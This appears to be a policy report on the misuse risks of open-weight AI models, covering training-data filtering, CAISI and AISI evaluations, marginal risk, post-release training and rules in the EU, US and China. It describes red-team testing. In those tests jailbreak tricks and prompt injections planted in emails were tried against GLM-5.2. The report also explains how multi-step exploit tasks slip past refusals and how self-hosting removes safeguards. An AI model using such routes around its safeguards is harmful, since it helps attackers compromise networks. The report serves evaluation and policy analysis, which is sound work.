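The filtering reduced the model's hacking ability by about 140 points on the odds scale that CAISI uses. The best US models gained more than 50 points a month on CAISI's general tests, so if hacking ability improved at a similar rate, the filtering set the model back by less than three months.

Nobody had independently verified Moonshot's figures when it announced them, and no later check has been confirmed. Outsiders would need both the internal test and the unfiltered version to repeat the comparison, but they have been able to test the released model since 4 November. Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, puts the released model only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark, though who ran that test is unconfirmed. If the result holds, it is striking, because Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic gave only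 a small number of companies access to Mythos.

OpenAI had tried something similar in biology, filtering hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halving some other biology data. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. Moonshot's comparison is more informative because it used two versions of the same model.

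Kimi K3 may be an accidental example of filtering. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder suggests this could explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other work, since Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests and the copied data would therefore contain few answers to them. The accusation is unproven, and K3's weakness could have other causes.

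### What GLM-5.2 refused and what it didn't

Developers can also train a model to refuse. CAISI tested this with 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get around refusals. CAISI also gave it ten exploit-development tasks, in which the model works as an agent for up to 300 turns, and it never refused.

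The difference is probably that a request to sabotage a company is obviously harmful, while most steps in building an exploit are the same ones a security engineer takes to prove that a flaw needs fixing. A long task gives the model many steps to judge and may never reveal its purpose. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive work either.

CAISI ran these tests with GLM-5.2's trained-in safeguards intact, and treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It warns that people who host a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist trick prompts well. The developer of a closed model can also screen requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban users.

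In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested but more than the American ones.

CAISI also examined a danger to legitimate users. An agent that works for hours may read hundreds of emails and documents, and an attacker can plant instructions in any of them. None of 31 publicly known attacks of this kind succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new ones, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models. If someone finds a reliable attack later, Z.ai can publish a corrected version, but any company still using the old copy will remain vulnerable.

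### Marginal risk and what to compare with

The usual measure for deciding whether to release weights is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. Few people argue that a developer should withhold weights just because someone could use them to cause some harm, since that standard would also rule out search engines, existing hacking tools and older models. OpenAI gave marginal risk more importance for gpt-oss than for its closed models, because a developer can do little about an open-weight model after releasing it.

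How much risk a release adds depends on what other open-weight models can already do. Wallace and colleagues found that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Withholding gpt-oss would therefore have kept little capability from someone who wanted to misuse it.

Moonshot instead compares its release with closed models. The Indian Express quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the developers of those closed models control their safeguards. Someone who can't get a closed model to help with misuse gains a lot from an equally capable model that no developer can monitor. K3.1 Pro also added capability beyond the open-weight models already available,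 since by Moonshot's own account it beat Kimi K3 at exploiting software flaws. The marginal risk of the release depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work, which Moonshot's comparison doesn't measure.

Judging each model only by its marginal risk also misses risk that accumulates across releases. Suppose an intruder has a 20% chance of breaking into a given kind of network with existing tools, and each new model adds five percentage points. After five releases the chance is 45%, although every developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little. Wallace and colleagues raise this objection to their own approach and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

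Long tasks make marginal risk harder to estimate. If older models can already do each step of an attack when a skilled person directs them, a new model may look unremarkable on tests of single steps even though it can connect the steps without that person. To detect this ability, a developer would have to test the old and new models on whole attacks and compare how many each completes.

### Unreliability as a form of protection

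Kimi K3 finished the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, someone who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success. A low success rate is therefore weak protection when an attacker can fail without consequence and try again.

On a live system, failing does cost something. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, each failure alerts the defenders with probability *d*, and an alert ends the campaign. The chance of success within ten attempts is then

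*p* (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*⁹), where *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

| Chance that a failure alerts the defenders | Chance of success within ten attempts, if *p* is 10% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 5% | 55% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 50% | 18% |

Good detection therefore reduces the value of repeated attempts far more than a small drop in the model's success rate would. Wallace and colleagues make a similar point about gpt-oss, which they estimated would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles at least once. That many attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own machines, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

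The figure of 367 also shows how inaccurate the independence assumption can be, since an agent with an independent 10% chance of solving each puzzle on every attempt would pass 75% after only 14 attempts.

Dependence between attempts on the same network protects any particular company better than it protects companies as a group. If an agent always succeeds against one network in ten and always fails against the other nine, repeated attempts on a randomly chosen company would still have only a 10% chance of success. But a criminal willing to extort any company could try 1,000 of them once each and get into about 100.

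A model's unreliability protects against misuse better in biology than in computer intrusion, because someone misusing a model also has to recognise when it has succeeded. An intruder can usually tell easily, but someone without expertise in biology may have no safe or quick way to tell a correct laboratory procedure from a plausible wrong one.

The table below compares a firm that has to check every result with a misuser who can make ten independent attempts unnoticed. It uses the same assumptions about checking and redoing work as the earlier METR example.

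| Success rate per attempt | Misuser's chance of at least one success in ten | Work the firm saves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | −15% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 25% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 65% |

At a 10% success rate, using the model wastes the firm's time but gives the misuser a good chance of succeeding. As the rate rises from 50% to 90%, the firm's savings more than double, while the misuser gains almost nothing. A model too unreliable for business can still be useful for misuse, so unreliability alone isn't a good argument that a release is safe. This comparison is simplified, because a model that becomes more reliable on one task also starts to complete harder ones, and a misuser who risks detection benefits from reliability too.

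### The lag as preparation time

Open-weight models trail closed ones, so closed models show defenders what open-weight models may later be able to do. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos follows the same logic. According to Fortune, the companies with access use it to find and patch flaws in critical software.

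Defenders may have to prepare for AI models that can take over protected networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every completed run. Unlike the network that Kimi K3 attacked, Zero Energy had no planted route for an intruder, and it ran automated protection on its machines. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done much better than Kimi K3 on the easier network, failed every time. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours and cost $168.

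OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured in July still holds, an open-weight model could match its result between January and April 2027. But AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made after February. Lags on long attacks have also tended toward the upper end of the range.

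The result is limited because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than the designers intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation, but advised British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

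Preparation time also helps only defenders who can act within it. A software company may be able to patch a flaw within days. With a lag of four to seven months, a hospital that needs a year to replace an old system would still be exposed for five to eight months after the lag ended. The lag is therefore a good reason for governments to give defenders early access and money, but a weaker reason to assume that a particular release will do no harm.

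### Further training after release

An evaluation before release measures only the model as it is then, so a safety assessment of Kimi K3 in July could not have measured the higher scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more reinforcement learning, and according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, its post-training used much more computing power than K3's. On the company's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. The model's hacking score also rose, despite the filtering.

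Few others could repeat what Moonshot did, though, because it had the original training software, specialist engineers and a very large amount of computing power. OpenAI had most of those advantages when it retrained gpt-oss, yet the model improved little in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues explain that the model had already been trained extensively as an agent, which left less to gain. How much a model can improve after release seems to depend on how much training the developer did beforehand.

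For most people who want to misuse a model, the easiest way to get a better one is to wait for the developer to release it. But a government or a large criminal group might train its own version, and new harnesses can raise performance without any training. Developers therefore need a safety margin between what a model can do at release and what they consider acceptable. CAISI and AISI don't fully measure that margin, because CAISI tested models with their trained-in safeguards in place and AISI made no special effort to maximize the performance of the open-weight ones.

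### Copies that nobody can recall

Once people have copied the weights, the developer can't withdraw the model, and nobody can monitor or pause a private copy. AISI calls the resulting misuse risk persistent and irreversible. A developer can restrict a closed model the same day it turns out to be more dangerous than expected, but learning this about an open-weight model mostly helps defenders understand the threat.

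A model's large size reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Even the smallest version of a model like Ergo needs several data-centre GPUs, so many people will use it through a hosting company. Hosts can screen requests, keep records and close accounts, and a law or a licence can require them to. But one host's safeguards don't protect against misuse of copies elsewhere, and the hardware needed for a given level of ability tends to shrink. On OSWorld-Pro, for example, Qwen 3.8 27B clicked far more accurately than a model about a hundred times its size.

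The inability to recall released weights matters less if the model adds nothing to what is already public. Recalling gpt-oss today would achieve little, because people could download stronger models instead. That inability matters most for the first open-weight model that can do something seriously harmful, and developers may not recognise that model before releasing it. If a model succeeds at a long attack 10% of the time, an evaluation with ten attempts has a 35% chance of seeing no successes. Running 30 attempts would lower that chance to about 4% and cost little compared with training the model.

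### What users gain from downloadable weights

The features that make a release hard to control also make it useful. AISI lists privacy first among the benefits of open weights. Privacy matters more for long tasks than for short questions because an agent may need the whole client folder to value a company or review a contract. A closed service can promise not to store that data, but the client has to trust the promise.

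Being able to keep the same model may be just as valuable. A firm that has spent weeks learning which jobs an agent can complete consistently would have to repeat at least some of that work whenever the model changed. With its own copy, the firm can decide when to upgrade. It has this control because released weights cannot be recalled, which also means that someone who misuses the model can keep using it.

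Independent research also needs weights, and AISI says its Model Transparency team does safety research that requires them. Before Kimi K3's weights came out, hosting arrangements limited what AISI and CAISI could test. The security company Irregular had its own copy, so it could run three sets of tests, ranging from single technical tasks to open-ended searches for flaws in real software. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model particularly effective at extending partial access into complete attacks. This finding is useful to defenders and suggests that K3's one success in AISI's simulation wasn't just luck.

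Defenders can also use the models. Moonshot argues that open access would let more organisations inspect their own software, especially old programs that rarely get a security review. The argument is reasonable, because many such organisations can't pay a specialist or send their code to an outside service. But after finding a flaw, defenders still have to write, test and install a repair, whereas an attacker can use the flaw immediately. It is unconfirmed whether open-weight models have helped defenders more than attackers.

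Competition is easier to measure. AISI compared costs on security tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so failed attempts don't distort the result.

| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model of similar ability | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

Moonshot also priced K3.1 Pro a third below K3, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Metro Libre. Such prices put pressure on closed developers even if their customers never download a model. The licences limit this pressure somewhat, because larger hosting companies need permission from Moonshot or Amazon to compete with them.

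How much people gain from open-weight models depends on how reliable the models are. An agent that fails most contract reviews mainly creates extra checking for a law firm, even if it is private, permanent and cheap.

### Where developers and governments stand

OpenAI and Moonshot both accept that a developer should test for misuse before releasing weights, but they use different thresholds. OpenAI asked whether a retrained gpt-oss would reach OpenAI's High risk level or go well beyond other open-weight models. Moonshot asks whether its model would be the most capable hacker of any kind, which allows the release of a much stronger model. Anthropic has kept its models closed and restricted access to Mythos further.

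AISI takes no side on whether developers should release weights. It describes the benefits as real and says that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. These approaches include measures during training, outside audits and access controls. CAISI assesses particular models in its reports but does not recommend whether developers should release them.

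US federal policy has mostly favoured open weights. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting them, and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open models. Kratsios' complaint about Kimi K3 concerns how Moonshot allegedly trained it, not whether companies should publish weights.

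China's government promotes open models while tightening its control over technology exports. Colville notes that open source was the main theme of November's World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator helps to host.

### Rules in the EU and the US

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture don't need the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and for companies that build on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

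This exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. Developers who publish the weights still have these duties, although some are hard to fulfil for private copies.

Kimi K3 probably exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Ergo has 55 billion active parameters and would need about 30 trillion tokens. The amount of training data is unconfirmed for both models. Their licences would probably disqualify them from the exemption anyway, because the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude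 licences that require a separate commercial agreement for some uses.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. An accounting firm that fine-tunes Ergo on its own valuations would use far less than that, as would most people who retrained a model for misuse. Such people would be unlikely to file documents with a regulator anyway.

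In the US, California requires developers to publish a report when they release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law took effect in January 2026 and has no general exemption for open weights. Its threshold is ten times the EU's. Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it, so it probably falls below. It is unconfirmed whether the federal government has adopted any binding rule specifically for open weights.

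Computing power is a convenient legal threshold because developers know it before testing a model. But it is a poor guide to whether the model can finish long tasks, which depends heavily on the kind of training. *Marathoner* reported large gains on long tasks with a nine-billion-parameter model, which would fall far below both thresholds.

### China's draft export controls

China's rules on technology exports are directly relevant to most of the strongest open-weight models. On 16 October, the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed changes to China's list of restricted exports. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) reports that the proposal covers 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws, according to The Indian Express.

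The proposal treats hosted services and downloadable models differently. Foreign customers could keep using a Chinese model through an app or a paid connection, even if it contained restricted technology. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) attributes this to a social-media account linked to Chinese state television. Installing that technology on machines abroad would fall under the controls, so the draft puts more conditions on the kind of access that gives users privacy and continuity.

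The commerce ministry plans to let developers release open-source models almost as soon as they report them, and to exempt technology that is already public, according to World Journal's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權*. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* also describes simplified licensing for open-source exports. The export controls would therefore not affect Kimi K3 or other weights that people have already downloaded.

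A temporary rule that took effect with the proposal requires exporters of the listed technologies to register until the final list comes into force. The account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, but it did not name any models. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, during the consultation, which closed on 15 November. It is unconfirmed whether Moonshot had to register the model, or whether the ministries have since settled the final list.
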